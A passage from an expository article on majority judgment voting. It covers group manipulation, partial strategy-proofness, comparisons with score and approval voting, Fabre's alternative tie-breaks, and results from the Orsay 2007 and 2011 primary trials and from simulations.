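| Voter 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority grade | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, voter 1 thinks A's final grade is right but B's is three steps too high. Voter 2 thinks B's is right but A's is three steps too high. They agree that voter 1 will lower A's grade to 0 and voter 2 will lower B's to 0. Both final grades fall to 0, which each voter thinks is right for the candidate they care about more and three steps too low for the other. If errors on the more important candidate count double, each voter's loss falls from 6 to 3.

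Neither voter could gain by misreporting alone, and each has a reason to break the agreement. If voter 2 keeps the promise but voter 1 grades A honestly, the final grades are 3 for A and 0 for B, which is voter 1's ideal. Such a deal would be hard to enforce under a secret ballot, but judges who publish their marks could check that each had kept it.

Some deals involving more candidates are more stable. Suppose three voters each honestly grade a different candidate 5 and the other two candidates 0. All three majority grades are 0, so each voter thinks one candidate's grade is five steps too low. If all three voters grade everyone 2 instead, each voter has one error of three steps and two errors of two. Voters who judge a result by its squared errors all prefer this to the honest result, since each voter's total falls from 25 to 17. Nobody can gain by breaking the deal, because the other two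 voters' 2s keep every median at 2.

Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices*, show that this weakness is not limited to the median. On a single scale, if no voter can gain by lying alone, no group can gain by lying together. This no longer holds when the results combine several scales. In a very large class of such cases, every rule that treats voters equally and meets some mild conditions on the results it can choose between lets some group gain by lying. Critics of majority judgment therefore cannot expect a better rule to remove the problem.

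### Voters who grade only some candidates

When there are many candidates, voters may have time to judge only a few. LaPrimaire.org, a French citizens' initiative, used majority judgment to nominate a candidate for the 2017 presidential election. Laraki and Varloot report that it assigned each voter five of the twelve finalists at random, and that each finalist received between 4,372 and 4,513 sets of grades. The organizers converted each finalist's grades into percentages before ranking the finalists. Paris has used the same conversion since 2020 for its participatory budget, where residents grade as many projects as they like.

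In a small jury, it matters more if one candidate receives one or two more grades than another. In an early version of their theory, Balinski and Laraki propose adding copies of a candidate's majority grade until the lists are equally long. Suppose five judges grade A 5, 4, 3, 3 and 1, and three judges grade B 4, 3 and 2. Both have a majority grade of 3, so B receives two extra 3s. After we strike out two 3s from each list, A has 5, 4 and 1 left and B has 4, 3 and 2. A ranks higher because its middle grade is now 4 and B's is 3. Striking out A's majority grades until the lists are the same length always gives the same order as adding copies to B's list.

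If voters can skip a candidate, those who care about that candidate's final grade cannot gain by doing so. Adding a grade above the majority grade either leaves the majority grade unchanged or raises it, but never past the new grade. Adding a grade below it either leaves it unchanged or lowers it, again never past the new grade. The no-show paradox arises only when voters compare two candidates, because an honest ballot may change one candidate's grade but not the other's.

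Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's theorem to juries of this kind. For each candidate, the final grade still comes from the submitted grades and a set of phantoms, but the phantoms may depend on the ballots of people who did not grade that candidate. This allows a correction for harsh or generous juries. In what Laraki and Varloot call a phantom-proxy mechanism, a formula uses an absent voter's grades for other candidates to predict the grade that voter would have given. The mechanism then applies an order function to the real and predicted grades together.

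Suppose three reviewers grade a conference paper 2, 2 and 3, and two reviewers who did not read it usually give 4s. The median of the three real grades is 2. If the formula predicts a 4 from each absent reviewer, the median of all five grades is 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the predictions are, since the paper may deserve its low grades.

The predictions also let voters manipulate the result in a new way. An absent reviewer who wanted the paper to do well could grade other papers more generously to raise the prediction. Laraki and Varloot's basic definition of strategy-proofness does not count this as manipulation, because it considers only the candidates a voter graded. They show that under a strategy-proof method, if a voter has graded two candidates, the grade for one cannot affect the other's result. They also study stronger definitions that account for a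 voter's freedom to abstain or leave a grade blank.

### When an opinion is a range

Voters may also be unsure of the right grade and prefer to give a range, such as Acceptable to Very Good. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) studies how groups choose ranges, including a range of expert forecasts and the start and end of a meeting. The natural extension of the median takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. If three voters submit 0 to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 4, the result is 2 to 4. The resulting lower end is never above the upper end, because each voter's lower end is at or below their upper end.

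Yu assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences over ranges, whose two ends correspond to two candidates' grades. As in Moulin's theorem, the strategy-proof rules that treat voters equally take the median of the ranges voters report and a set of fixed ranges, which has one more member than there are voters.

Yu then adds efficiency, which requires that no other range be better for some voter and at least as good for everyone else. With an odd number of voters, the median rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats voters equally. The median's advantage is therefore stronger than on a single scale, where many phantom rules, including the linear median, are also efficient. The advantage does not extend to three or more candidates, where honest medians can be inefficient, as in the example with three favourites. Yu cites a theorem by Nehring and Puppe that efficient,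 strategy-proof rules are almost dictatorial in more than two dimensions.

With an even number of voters, no rule meets Yu's three conditions. Suppose one voter's ideal range is 0 to 5 and another's is 2 to 3. Taking the lower of the two middle values for each end of the range, as majority judgment does for grades, gives 0 to 3. If the first voter cares more about the upper end and the second more about the lower end, both prefer the range 2 to 5. Taking the higher middle values gives 2 to 5, but if their priorities are reversed, both prefer the range 0 to 3.

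Groups can manipulate the median of ranges, just as they can manipulate grades for two candidates. Yu proves that a rule is safe from group manipulation only if it fixes one end of the range in advance or depends on a single person's report.

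## Can a voter gain by misreporting grades when the winner is what matters?

Majority judgment loses its protection against false grades when voters care about who finishes ahead. Three voters grade A and B:

| | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 1 | A |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Majority grade | 4 | 3 | |

A wins with a majority grade of 4 against B's 3. If voter 1 lowers A's grade from 4 to 2, A's grades become 5, 2 and 1, so its majority grade falls to 2 and B wins. Voter 3 could also make B win by raising B's grade from 3 to 5, which would raise B's majority grade to 5.

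### Lowering one candidate or raising the other

Each of these voters can move only one of the two final grades. Voter 1 cannot raise B's because they already gave B a 5, and voter 3 cannot lower A's because they already gave A a 1, which is below A's final grade. Majority judgment is therefore only partially strategy-proof in ranking. When A is ahead, a voter who prefers B may be able to lower A's final grade or raise B's, but never both.

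To prove this, suppose A's majority grade, *a*, is higher than B's, *b*. Only a voter who gave A at least *a* can lower A's majority grade, and only a voter who gave B at most *b* can raise B's. A voter who can do both must therefore have graded A above B, and so does not prefer B.

Balinski and Laraki prove that, if the scale has enough grades, the order functions are the only grading methods that meet their basic conditions and have this property. The proof above works for any rule that is strategy-proof in grading. The linear median is such a rule, so it also has the property, but it fails their monotonicity condition.

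Balinski and Laraki also prove that no method of this kind is fully strategy-proof in ranking, a result they call the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under a fully strategy-proof method, a voter who prefers B could neither lower A's final grade nor raise B's. Such a method would also be partially strategy-proof, so by the previous result it would have to be an order function. But no order function is fully strategy-proof. If the final grade is the highest one given, any voter can raise B's to the top of the scale. Under any other order function, a voter who honestly grades B 5 and A 4 can sometimes lower A's final grade by changing the 4 to 0, if that 4 is A's final grade.

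The proof also shows that the only voters who may gain by misreporting are those who think well of both candidates, like voter 1, or poorly of both. A voter who grades A below A's majority grade and B above B's is already doing everything possible to lower A's majority grade and raise B's. The voters who may gain cannot have a very strong preference between the two on the grading scale. With majority grades of 4 for A and 3 for B, a voter who can lower A's must have given A at least a 4, and so can prefer B by only one step. A voter who can raise B's must have given B at most a 3, and so can prefer B by at most three steps.

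Balinski and Laraki say that the argument carries over to groups acting together. This is true if all the members are in a position to move the same candidate's grade, but not if some can lower A and others can raise B:

| | Honest A | Honest B | False A | False B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
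| Voter 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority grade | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Voter 1 alone can lower A's median grade to 2, which still beats B's 1, and voter 2 alone can raise B's to 3, which still loses to A's 4. Together they can elect B, although three of the five voters prefer A. The limit on what one voter can do therefore protects much less against an organized campaign that can reach both enthusiasts and cynics.

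### The advantage over score voting

Score voting gives almost every voter both options at once, because any change to a grade changes the total. The difference shows in an election with five voters:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Majority grade | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 15 |

A wins under both methods. Voters 4 and 5 prefer B, but under majority judgment they cannot make B win, even together. Both have graded A below 4 and B above 3, so exaggerating does not change the medians. Under score voting, voter 4 alone can elect B by voting (0,5) instead of (3,4), which lowers A's total to 15 and raises B's to 16.

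This example is a favorable case for majority judgment because the two candidates are polarized, meaning that as we go down the list of voters, A's grades never rise and B's never fall. Balinski and Laraki show that no voter can gain by misreporting on such pairs. Take an odd number of voters in this order and suppose A's majority grade is higher than B's. The middle voter gives both candidates their majority grades and so prefers A. Everyone above the middle voter grades A at least as high and B at least as low. Together with the middle voter, they form a majority whose grades keep A's final grade from falling and B's from rising, and none of them prefers B.

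By contrast, the candidates in the first example are not polarized, since voter 1 grades both higher than voter 3 does.

Balinski and Laraki also compare the two methods using the marks that nine judges gave six leading skaters at the 2001 Four Continents Championships. With averages, any one judge could have made the final order match their own by changing only their own marks, without reversing their order of the skaters. The second judge, for example, ranked Savoie fifth, but the average put him third. This judge could have moved him to fifth without changing any mark by more than 0.7 points on a 12-point scale.

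Under majority judgment, no judge could have changed the first two places, and two of the nine judges could have changed nothing. Four others could only have swapped two neighbouring skaters. But the second judge could have moved Savoie from third to fifth, so the median reduced the opportunities for manipulation without removing them. These comparisons assume that a judge knows everyone else's marks, although skating judges learned only some of them during the competition.

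### Two theorems about different voters

Balinski and Laraki prove that a voter can never gain by misreporting a grade, while Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a decisive strategy-proof rule must ignore everything except voters' rankings. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they assume different things about what voters want.

Voter 1 in the first example thinks A deserves a 4 and B a 5. If everyone is honest, the final grades are 4 for A and 3 for B, so A's grade is right and B's is two steps too low. If voter 1 lies, A's final grade falls to 2 and B's stays at 3, so B wins but both grades are two steps too low. The lie helps a voter who cares only about who wins, but it hurts one who cares only about the final grades, because it doubles the total error from 2 to 4. A voter who cares about both gains by lying if B's victory matters more to them than the two extra steps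 of error.

Balinski and Laraki's theorem about honest grading does not cover a voter who only wants B to win, because that voter's preferences over the final grades are not single-peaked.

The same example shows why Dasgupta and Maskin reach the opposite conclusion. The ballots (4,5) and (2,5) both rank B above A, but they elect different candidates. A voter who prefers B and cares only about who wins will submit the second ballot, however strong that preference is. If the size of a gap or the level of a grade can decide an election, a voter will sometimes have a reason to misstate it.

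Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the result is used. In a wine competition that gives a medal to every wine reaching a certain grade, a judge has good reason to care about each wine's final grade and little reason to push one wine below another. Balinski and Laraki's assumption fits such juries well. It fits less well when a jury has to fill a limited number of places, as when the Dauphine laboratory ranked students for fellowships. Even if the judges are equally expert and conscientious, a student who moves up the ranking can take a fellowship from another.

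Some judges also have loyalties. Balinski and Laraki cite a statistical analysis of skating that found signs of bloc judging or vote trading, with the United States, Canada, Germany and Italy on one side and Russia, Ukraine, France and Poland on the other. A judge who wants one country's skater to win gold is much closer to the voter in Dasgupta and Maskin's model than to a neutral assessor.

In an election for a single office, only one candidate takes power and the other candidates' final grades usually have no legal effect, which favours Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption. Balinski and Laraki reply that many people vote to send a message, and cite a French poll from April 2007, twelve days before the first round of the presidential election. In that poll, 55% said they would vote for the candidate closest to their ideas even if that candidate had little chance of reaching the run-off, while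 32% said they would vote for the candidate on their side with the best chance.

The poll is good evidence that many voters care about more than who wins. But it asked about the first round of a two-round election, where supporters of a minor candidate expect to vote again. It also does not show that these voters would want a rival's final grade to be accurate. Someone who votes Green to send a message might be happy to see every other candidate rejected.

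In a large election, one ballot is very unlikely to change either the winner or any candidate's majority grade, so a voter who wants to change either has little to gain by misreporting grades. Voters may grade honestly because they like to say what they think. This is a reasonable hope for majority judgment, but also for score voting.

### Approval voting and the choice of a cut-off

Under approval voting, a voter who approves B and not A cannot help B against A any further by exaggerating. If voters see candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable, they have no reason to misreport.

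Most voters have finer opinions and must decide which grades count as approval. Suppose everyone in our two examples approves the candidates they grade 3 or higher. In the first example, A and B tie with two approvals each. Voter 1 approves both and can elect B by not approving A. In the second example, A wins by four approvals to three, and voter 4 can force a tie in the same way.

| | Majority judgment | Score voting | Approval voting, cut-off at 3 |
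|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters, honest result | A wins, 4 to 3 | A wins, 10 to 9 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| Voters who can elect B alone | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Five voters, honest result | A wins, 4 to 3 | A wins, 18 to 15 | A wins, 4 to 3 |
| Voters who can elect B alone | None | 4 | None, but 4 can force a tie |

The table shows that approval voting can give voters fewer chances to gain by misreporting than majority judgment in one election and more in another. The results also depend on the cut-off for approval. If approval in the second example required a grade of at least 4, A would win by three approvals to two, and neither of B's supporters could change that by misreporting.

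It is also hard to say whether a voter who moves the cut-off is being dishonest. In October 2011, during the French Socialist Party's presidential primary, 284 voters in Alfortville, near Paris, filled in both a majority judgment ballot and an approval ballot. Balinski and Laraki report that nobody approved one candidate while withholding approval from another they had given the same grade or a higher one. But the cut-offs varied widely, with a third of voters starting at Good, a quarter at Very Good, a fifth at Acceptable and 8.5% at Excellent.

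An approval voter can therefore vote strategically without ranking anyone falsely or contradicting a stated opinion. Supporters of approval voting can count this in its favour, since a strategic ballot still contains true information. Balinski and Laraki object that a tick has no fixed meaning, and they use the name "approval judgment" for a version whose ballot includes a definition of approval. A definition would give honest voters a common standard, but a voter who cares only about the winner could still ignore it.

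### Why strategic voters use the ends of the scale

With two candidates, a voter who cares only about who wins never gets a worse result by giving the preferred candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade. This holds under both score voting and majority judgment, because a higher grade never hurts a candidate and a lower one never helps. If every voter does this, the candidate the majority prefers wins under either method.

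Such a result does not reflect the intensity of preferences. In the example of the domination paradox, three voters grade candidates A and B (5,1), (1,2) and (3,4), and majority judgment elects A. If all three exaggerate, the ballots become (5,0), (0,5) and (0,5), and B wins. The first voter's four-step preference for A now counts the same as each of the other voters' one-step preferences for B. The third voter can also elect B alone, by lowering A from 3 to 0 on the original ballots.

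If only some voters exaggerate, those who grade honestly lose influence to them. Under score voting, a voter who prefers one candidate to another by one point but reports a five-point gap has five times the effect on the difference between the candidates' totals. The result then depends partly on how willing each voter is to exaggerate.

With three or more candidates, a voter also has to decide how to grade those in the middle. In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier study this for large elections under rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. They prove that if two rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, the rules are strategically equivalent, meaning that strategic voters can produce the same equilibrium results under both.

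In a large electorate, each additional point raises the chance of changing the winner by the same small amount. Suppose a voter values a win for A at 10, a win for B at 6 and a win for C at 0. The voter gives A the most points and C the fewest. An extra point for B gains the voter 6 if it changes the winner from C to B, and loses the voter 4 if it changes the winner from A to B.

If both near-ties are equally likely, each point for B helps more than it hurts, so the voter should give B the maximum. If a near-tie between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, the possible loss outweighs the possible gain by 8 to 6, and the voter should give B nothing. A middle grade is never better than the best extreme grade, and is as good only when the gains and losses balance exactly.

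A score ballot that gives each candidate either the maximum or the minimum grade is equivalent to an approval ballot, whatever the scale. Under these assumptions, adding more grades to an approval ballot changes nothing important. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage 2013) finds in simulations that score and approval voting are both among the most vulnerable of eight rules, which is consistent with a close strategic resemblance between them.

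Intensity still has some influence, because it helps decide which candidates receive the maximum. If the same voter valued B at 9 instead of 6, a point for B could gain the voter 9 by electing B over C, or lose 1 by electing B over A. The voter would then support B unless a near-tie between A and B was more than nine times as likely as one between B and C. But the ballot no longer records how strongly the voter feels, so someone who adores both A and B may submit the same ballot as someone who barely tolerates B.

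*Overstating*, an earlier version of the paper, uses the result to explain why most real elections ask voters for so little information. There is little point in asking voters how strongly they feel if strategic voters would exaggerate. But a more detailed ballot may still be worth having if many voters are honest.

The argument also depends on the electorate being large. Suppose a committee member grades three options from 0 to 2 and values B winning at 6, C at 1 and A at 0. Before this member votes, A has 6 points, C has 5, and B is equally likely to have 2, 3 or 4. A random draw breaks ties. If the member gives B 2 points and A none, the average value of the result is 1 when C gets 0 or 2 points, but about 1.1 when C gets 1. With 1 point, C ties with A and may stop A from winning, but doesn't overtake B if B reaches 6.

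### Middle grades under majority judgment

Núñez and Laslier's theorem applies to rules that add up voters' grades, so it does not cover majority judgment, which uses the median. Under the median, a middle grade can be the best choice even for a voter who cares only about the winner.

Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and gives A a 5 and C a 0. The two other voters have given B a 5 and a 1, so B's final grade will be whatever this voter chooses from 1 to 5. C's final grade will be 2. A's will be either 4 or 1, but the voter doesn't know which.

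| Voter's grade for B | Winner if A's final grade is 4 | Winner if A's final grade is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 0 | A | C |

Giving B a 3 is best in both cases because it keeps B below A when A can win and above C when A cannot. Balinski and Laraki similarly argue that voters have strategic reasons to use more than two grades. Giving A and B the top grade may harm A, and giving B and C the bottom grade may harm B if A cannot win.

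This advantage over score voting depends on voters being uncertain which candidates are in contention. If polls show that only two candidates have a serious chance, supporters of each again have a reason to give their candidate the top grade and the rival the bottom grade. They can still grade everyone else honestly without much risk, so the minor candidates' final grades may be more truthful than those of the leading two.

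Balinski and Laraki also consider groups of voters who coordinate. They call a candidate a strong-equilibrium winner if some set of ballots elects the candidate and no group can change its votes to elect someone its members all prefer. They prove that a candidate is a strong-equilibrium winner if and only if the candidate is a Condorcet winner, under any method that lets any majority elect any candidate it chooses, whatever the other voters do. These methods include majority judgment, score voting, approval voting and plurality rule, but not Borda's rule.

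One half of the proof is immediate, because a majority that prefers some rival to the winner can elect that rival. For the other half, suppose that under majority judgment every voter gives the Condorcet winner a 5 and every other candidate a 0. Any group that prefers a particular rival contains less than half the voters, so whatever its members do, a majority still gives the Condorcet winner a 5 and the rival a 0.

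When voters are well informed and well organized, all these methods give the same result as majority rule, and intensity has no effect on who wins. If there is no Condorcet winner, no result is stable, because some majority can always overturn it. The ballots in the proof are unrealistic, since even the winner's strongest opponents give a 5. But Balinski and Laraki show that majority judgment also has a strong equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner receives their honest majority grade and every candidate receives honest grades from a majority of voters. The grades can therefore preserve some honest information even when strategic voting determines the winner.

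### Other ways of breaking ties between medians

With six or seven verbal grades, several candidates often share a majority grade, so a close election may depend on the tie-break. Fabre (2020), in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median*, compares majority judgment with three alternatives that also elect a candidate with the highest median. All three use the share of voters who graded a candidate above the median, called proponents, and the share who graded the candidate below it, called opponents:

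- the typical judgment subtracts the opponents' share from the proponents' share;
- the usual judgment divides that difference by the share of voters who gave the median grade;
- the central judgment compares the relative sizes of the two groups.

These rules can disagree about real candidates. In the OpinionWay poll of April 2011, Sarkozy and Chevènement both had the majority grade Poor:

| Rule | Sarkozy | Chevènement | Ranked higher |
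|---|---|---|---|
| Majority judgment, largest share | 46.9% above | 43.1% above | Sarkozy |
| Typical judgment, difference in percentage points | 5.6 | 10.9 | Chevènement |
| Usual judgment, difference divided by median share | 0.47 | 0.44 | Sarkozy |
| Central judgment, proponents per opponent | 1.14 | 1.34 | Chevènement |

All four rules limit an individual voter in the same way. Suppose A and B share a majority grade and a voter's honest grade for B is higher than for A. The voter can worsen A's position in the tie-break only if their honest grade for A is at or above the shared grade, and can improve B's only if their honest grade for B is at or below it. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so the voter can do at most one of the two. Partial strategy-proofness is therefore no reason to prefer majority judgment's tie-break to Fabre's alternatives.

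The rules differ in how much a few false grades can change the result. Fabre points out that majority judgment's tie-break is not continuous, so a tiny change in the shares can move a candidate a long way in the ranking. Suppose A and B have the same median grade, and A has 45% proponents and 44.9% opponents, while B has 30% and 20%. Majority judgment ranks A first because the largest of these four shares is A's proponents. Now suppose 0.1% of voters, who graded both candidates above the median but prefer B, move A below it. A then has 44.9% proponents and 45% opponents. B wins because the largest share is now A's opponents.

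Under all three alternatives, B was already well ahead before anyone lied. A few false grades can change the winner under these rules too, but under a continuous rule such as the usual judgment, only when the candidates' scores were already close. Majority judgment can reverse a result because one candidate's proponents and opponents are almost equal in number, even if the rival's shares are very different.

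Balinski and Laraki defend their tie-break with a theorem that distinguishes it from other median-based rules. Fabre replies that the theorem holds only for non-discrete scales. On a scale with a fixed list of grades, which is what voters would use, other median rules are both monotonic and continuous. Fabre considers the remaining properties that distinguish majority judgment to be peculiarities that few people would have looked for. Those who value agreement with majority rule on polarized pairs can still object that the other median rules do not guarantee it.

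### Voters who are unsure of the grade

*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends majority judgment to ballots on which voters can express doubt about a candidate as well as approval. For each candidate, a voter may spread 100% probability over the grades, for instance 60% that A would be a Great president and 40% that A would be a Terrible one.

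Their method turns each ballot into a series of answers to threshold questions, such as how likely A is to be at least Good. It combines the voters' answers to each question with the linear median. Suppose the first voter gives A the 60–40 split, the second is certain that A would be Good, and the third is certain that A would be Average:

| Is A at least ... | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Combined answer |
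|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great? | 60% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Good? | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Average? | 60% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

With three voters, the phantoms are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Voter 1 wants the combined answer to the first question to be closer to 60%, but claiming to be certain that A is Great would leave it at 33%. If the method averaged the answers instead, the same lie would raise the combined answer from 20% to 33%.

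Laraki and Varloot call this property level-strategyproofness. For any threshold, no voter can bring the group's probability closer to their own by misreporting. If all the voters are certain, the combined probabilities are the shares of voters who chose each grade, which majority judgment needs to rank the candidates. Laraki and Varloot therefore chose the linear median over the ordinary one, which would return a single grade in that case and hide the division among the voters.

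The extended method avoids Condorcet cycles and keeps the ranking of two candidates independent of the others. It also resists some forms of manipulation, but a voter who cares only about the winner can still gain by misreporting. Ordinary ballots are still allowed, so voter 1 in the opening example can elect B by pretending to think less of A. Voters with real doubts can also exaggerate by claiming to be certain.

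## Strategic grading in experiments, elections and simulations

The best-documented trial of majority judgment is the one Balinski and Laraki organized in Orsay in 2007. Letters, posters, an article in the town magazine and a public meeting had explained the method in advance. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially in the three precincts, 1,752 (74%) also filled in a majority judgment ballot, and 1,733 of these ballots were valid. The precincts were not typical of France. The centrist François Bayrou won 25.5% of the official vote there, compared with 18.6% nationally, and Jean-Marie Le Pen won 5.9%, compared with 10.4%.

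### How the Orsay voters used the scale

Voters gave low grades freely and high grades sparingly:

| | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Acceptable | Poor | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number per ballot | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 2.27 | 4.55 |
| Voters whose highest grade this was | 52% | 37% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

Candidates left unmarked counted as Reject, and there was about one of these for every two ballots. Nearly three-quarters of voters used four or five of the six grades, and only 3% used one or two, so very few gave only the highest and lowest grades.

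The third of voters who named no single favourite consists of 11% who gave several Excellents, 16% who gave several Very Goods and nothing higher, and 6% who gave several Goods and nothing higher. Voters often gave even the leading candidates the same grade, and 23% did so for Bayrou and the Socialist Ségolène Royal.

The three precincts were similar in how voters used the grades on individual ballots, as well as in average grades. The shares of voters who used Very Good exactly twice were 19.7%, 22.0% and 20.4%. Balinski and Laraki also compared ten random groups of 50 voters, which averaged between 0.5 and 0.9 Excellents per ballot, but random groups from one electorate are usually similar.

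### What a trial without stakes can show

The Orsay ballots did not count towards electing anyone, and Balinski and Laraki say that the participants "had no incentive to evaluate strategically". They accept that some would have done so in a binding election. The trial is therefore good evidence of how people grade to express an opinion, but weak evidence of how they would grade to stop a rival.

The grades matched later voting. If we assign each voter to whichever of Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy they graded higher and split ties evenly, Royal gets 52.3%. In the run-off two weeks later, she won 51.3% in the same precincts. But this check uses only the order of the two grades, so a voter who exaggerated by grading Royal Excellent and Sarkozy Reject would have counted the same as one who honestly graded them Good and Acceptable.

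The official vote on the same day suggests that stakes affect whether people vote strategically. In Orsay, 13.8% of participants gave their highest grade to one of six minor candidates of the left and the Greens, but those candidates won only 7.5% of the official vote in the three precincts. Balinski and Laraki conclude that nearly half of these candidates' supporters voted strategically for Royal or Sarkozy. Plurality voting gives supporters of minor candidates an unusually strong reason to do this, so the figure does not measure how many would exaggerate under majority judgment. It does show that people who grade candidates honestly in a trial may vote strategically in an official election the same day.

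In another trial on the same day, the economists Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim asked 2,836 voters in six precincts elsewhere in France to give each of the twelve candidates 0, 1 or 2 points. The average ballot had 1.68 twos, 2.69 ones and 7.64 zeros. Balinski and Laraki point out that the Orsay voters gave the highest grade each of them used to an average of 1.64 candidates. They infer that a 2 meant "the best of these candidates" rather than any fixed level of merit.

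This suggests that numbers encourage comparison more than words do, but the two trials also took place in different towns and used scales of different lengths. Voters in the numerical trial gave more ones than twos, so they were not simply using the ends of the scale. When nothing is at stake, voters seem willing to use middle grades under score voting too.

### Balinski and Laraki's tests on real ballots

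To measure the effect of exaggeration, Balinski and Laraki drew 10,000 random samples from the Orsay ballots. In each sample they found the winner and runner-up under a given method. They then let some of the runner-up's supporters raise the runner-up and lower the winner as far as the ballot allowed, while everyone else stayed honest. The manipulation counted as successful if the original winner no longer won. They tried two assumptions about who exaggerates:

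- Strong supporters: everyone who graded the runner-up at least two levels above the winner.
- 30% of supporters: 30% of all voters who graded the runner-up higher.

They ran the tests on all 1,733 ballots and on a subset of 501 that resembled the national first-round vote. For approval voting, they assumed that voters approve every candidate they grade at or above a fixed level, either Good or Very Good. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the manipulation succeeded:

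| Ballots, sample size, who exaggerates | Majority judgment | Score voting | Borda's rule | Approval, from Good | Approval, from Very Good | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 101, strong supporters | 31 | 94 | 81 | 45 | 36 | 51 |
| All, 101, 30% of supporters | 39 | 87 | 68 | 56 | 40 | 17 |
| All, 201, strong supporters | 26 | 98 | 81 | 36 | 20 | 62 |
| All, 201, 30% of supporters | 38 | 92 | 97 | 52 | 25 | 82 |
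| National, 101, strong supporters | 61 | 100 | 93 | 86 | 84 | 70 |
| National, 101, 30% of supporters | 54 | 98 | 79 | 88 | 86 | 46 |
| National, 201, strong supporters | 75 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| National, 201, 30% of supporters | 64 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 94 |

Majority judgment resisted exaggeration better than score voting and Borda's rule in all eight tests, usually by a wide margin. It was the most resistant of all the methods in only four tests, although Balinski and Laraki say that it was more stable than all the others. Approval voting with a cut-off at Very Good did better in two tests, and majority rule did better in the other two.

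The figures for majority rule are not quite comparable with the rest, because a success here means only that the false ballots created a cycle, which may not help the runner-up.

The test also covers only one kind of strategy. Neither group of exaggerators could succeed under a two-round run-off, but voters can manipulate a run-off in other ways, for instance by helping a weak opponent reach the second round. The first assumption probably also favours majority judgment, because voters who see a wide gap between two candidates are less often able to gain by exaggerating.

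Balinski and Laraki also analyzed the race between Bayrou and Royal using all the Orsay ballots. Both candidates had the majority grade Good. Bayrou ranked higher because 44.3% of voters graded him above Good, a larger share than graded him below Good or graded Royal either above or below it. About 33% of voters preferred Royal, but more than a quarter of them could not help her by changing their grades, since they had already graded her above Good and Bayrou below it. Balinski and Laraki divided the rest into groups by the grades they had given and assumed that between a quarter and a half of each group would exaggerate.

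Bayrou still won, which they present as a sign of resistance to strategic grading. But his share of grades above Good had fallen to 42.2%, and Royal's had risen to 42.0%. If each group had contained a tenth more exaggerators, Royal would have won.

### The 2011 primary trials

Balinski and Laraki repeated the 30% test with the Alfortville ballots from the Socialist primary of 2011, and with ballots from the same primary in Fresnes, another town near Paris. In Fresnes, 457 people (77% of those who voted officially) graded the candidates on seven levels and also ranked them. The percentages of successful manipulations were:

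| Town and sample size | Majority judgment | Plurality rule | Approval voting | Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfortville, 101 | 0 | 0 | 33.2 | not tested |
| Alfortville, 151 | 0 | 0 | 75.8 | not tested |
| Fresnes, 101 | 10.7 | 17.8 | not tested | 99.9 |
| Fresnes, 151 | 44.1 | 50.1 | not tested | 100 |

The zeros in Alfortville are partly due to François Hollande's comfortable lead under both majority judgment and plurality rule, as Balinski and Laraki acknowledge. Under approval voting he led Martine Aubry by only 87.3% to 85.2%, so the table partly measures how close each race was. Results are easier to overturn under a method that regularly produces narrow margins, but one electorate cannot show whether approval voting generally does.

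In Fresnes, the success rate of strategic grading under majority judgment quadrupled when the samples grew from 101 ballots to 151. Random variation matters less in larger samples, so as the samples grow, the rate will approach 100% if the group assumed to grade strategically is large enough to change the result on the full set of ballots, and zero if it is too small. A percentage from samples of 101 or 151 voters therefore cannot be applied to a national election.

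### When every potential supporter joins in

Independent researchers have mostly used a harder test, which counts an election as manipulable if all the voters who prefer some losing candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by coordinating their votes while everyone else votes honestly. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) applies this test to American elections and to film ratings by Netflix users, but only for ranked-ballot rules.

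Earlier simulations with the same two sources did include majority judgment. They covered 162 American elections and 2,243 groups of three to eleven films, which users had rated from one to five stars. Majority judgment was manipulable more often than plurality rule and much more often than instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Score voting and approval voting were among the most vulnerable rules.

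With eleven films, a coalition could elect about eight of the ten losing films under majority judgment, almost any of them under score voting and approval voting, and about 0.3 of them on average under instant-runoff voting. These simulations support Balinski and Laraki's claim that majority judgment resists manipulation better than score voting, but not the claim that it does so better than every other method.

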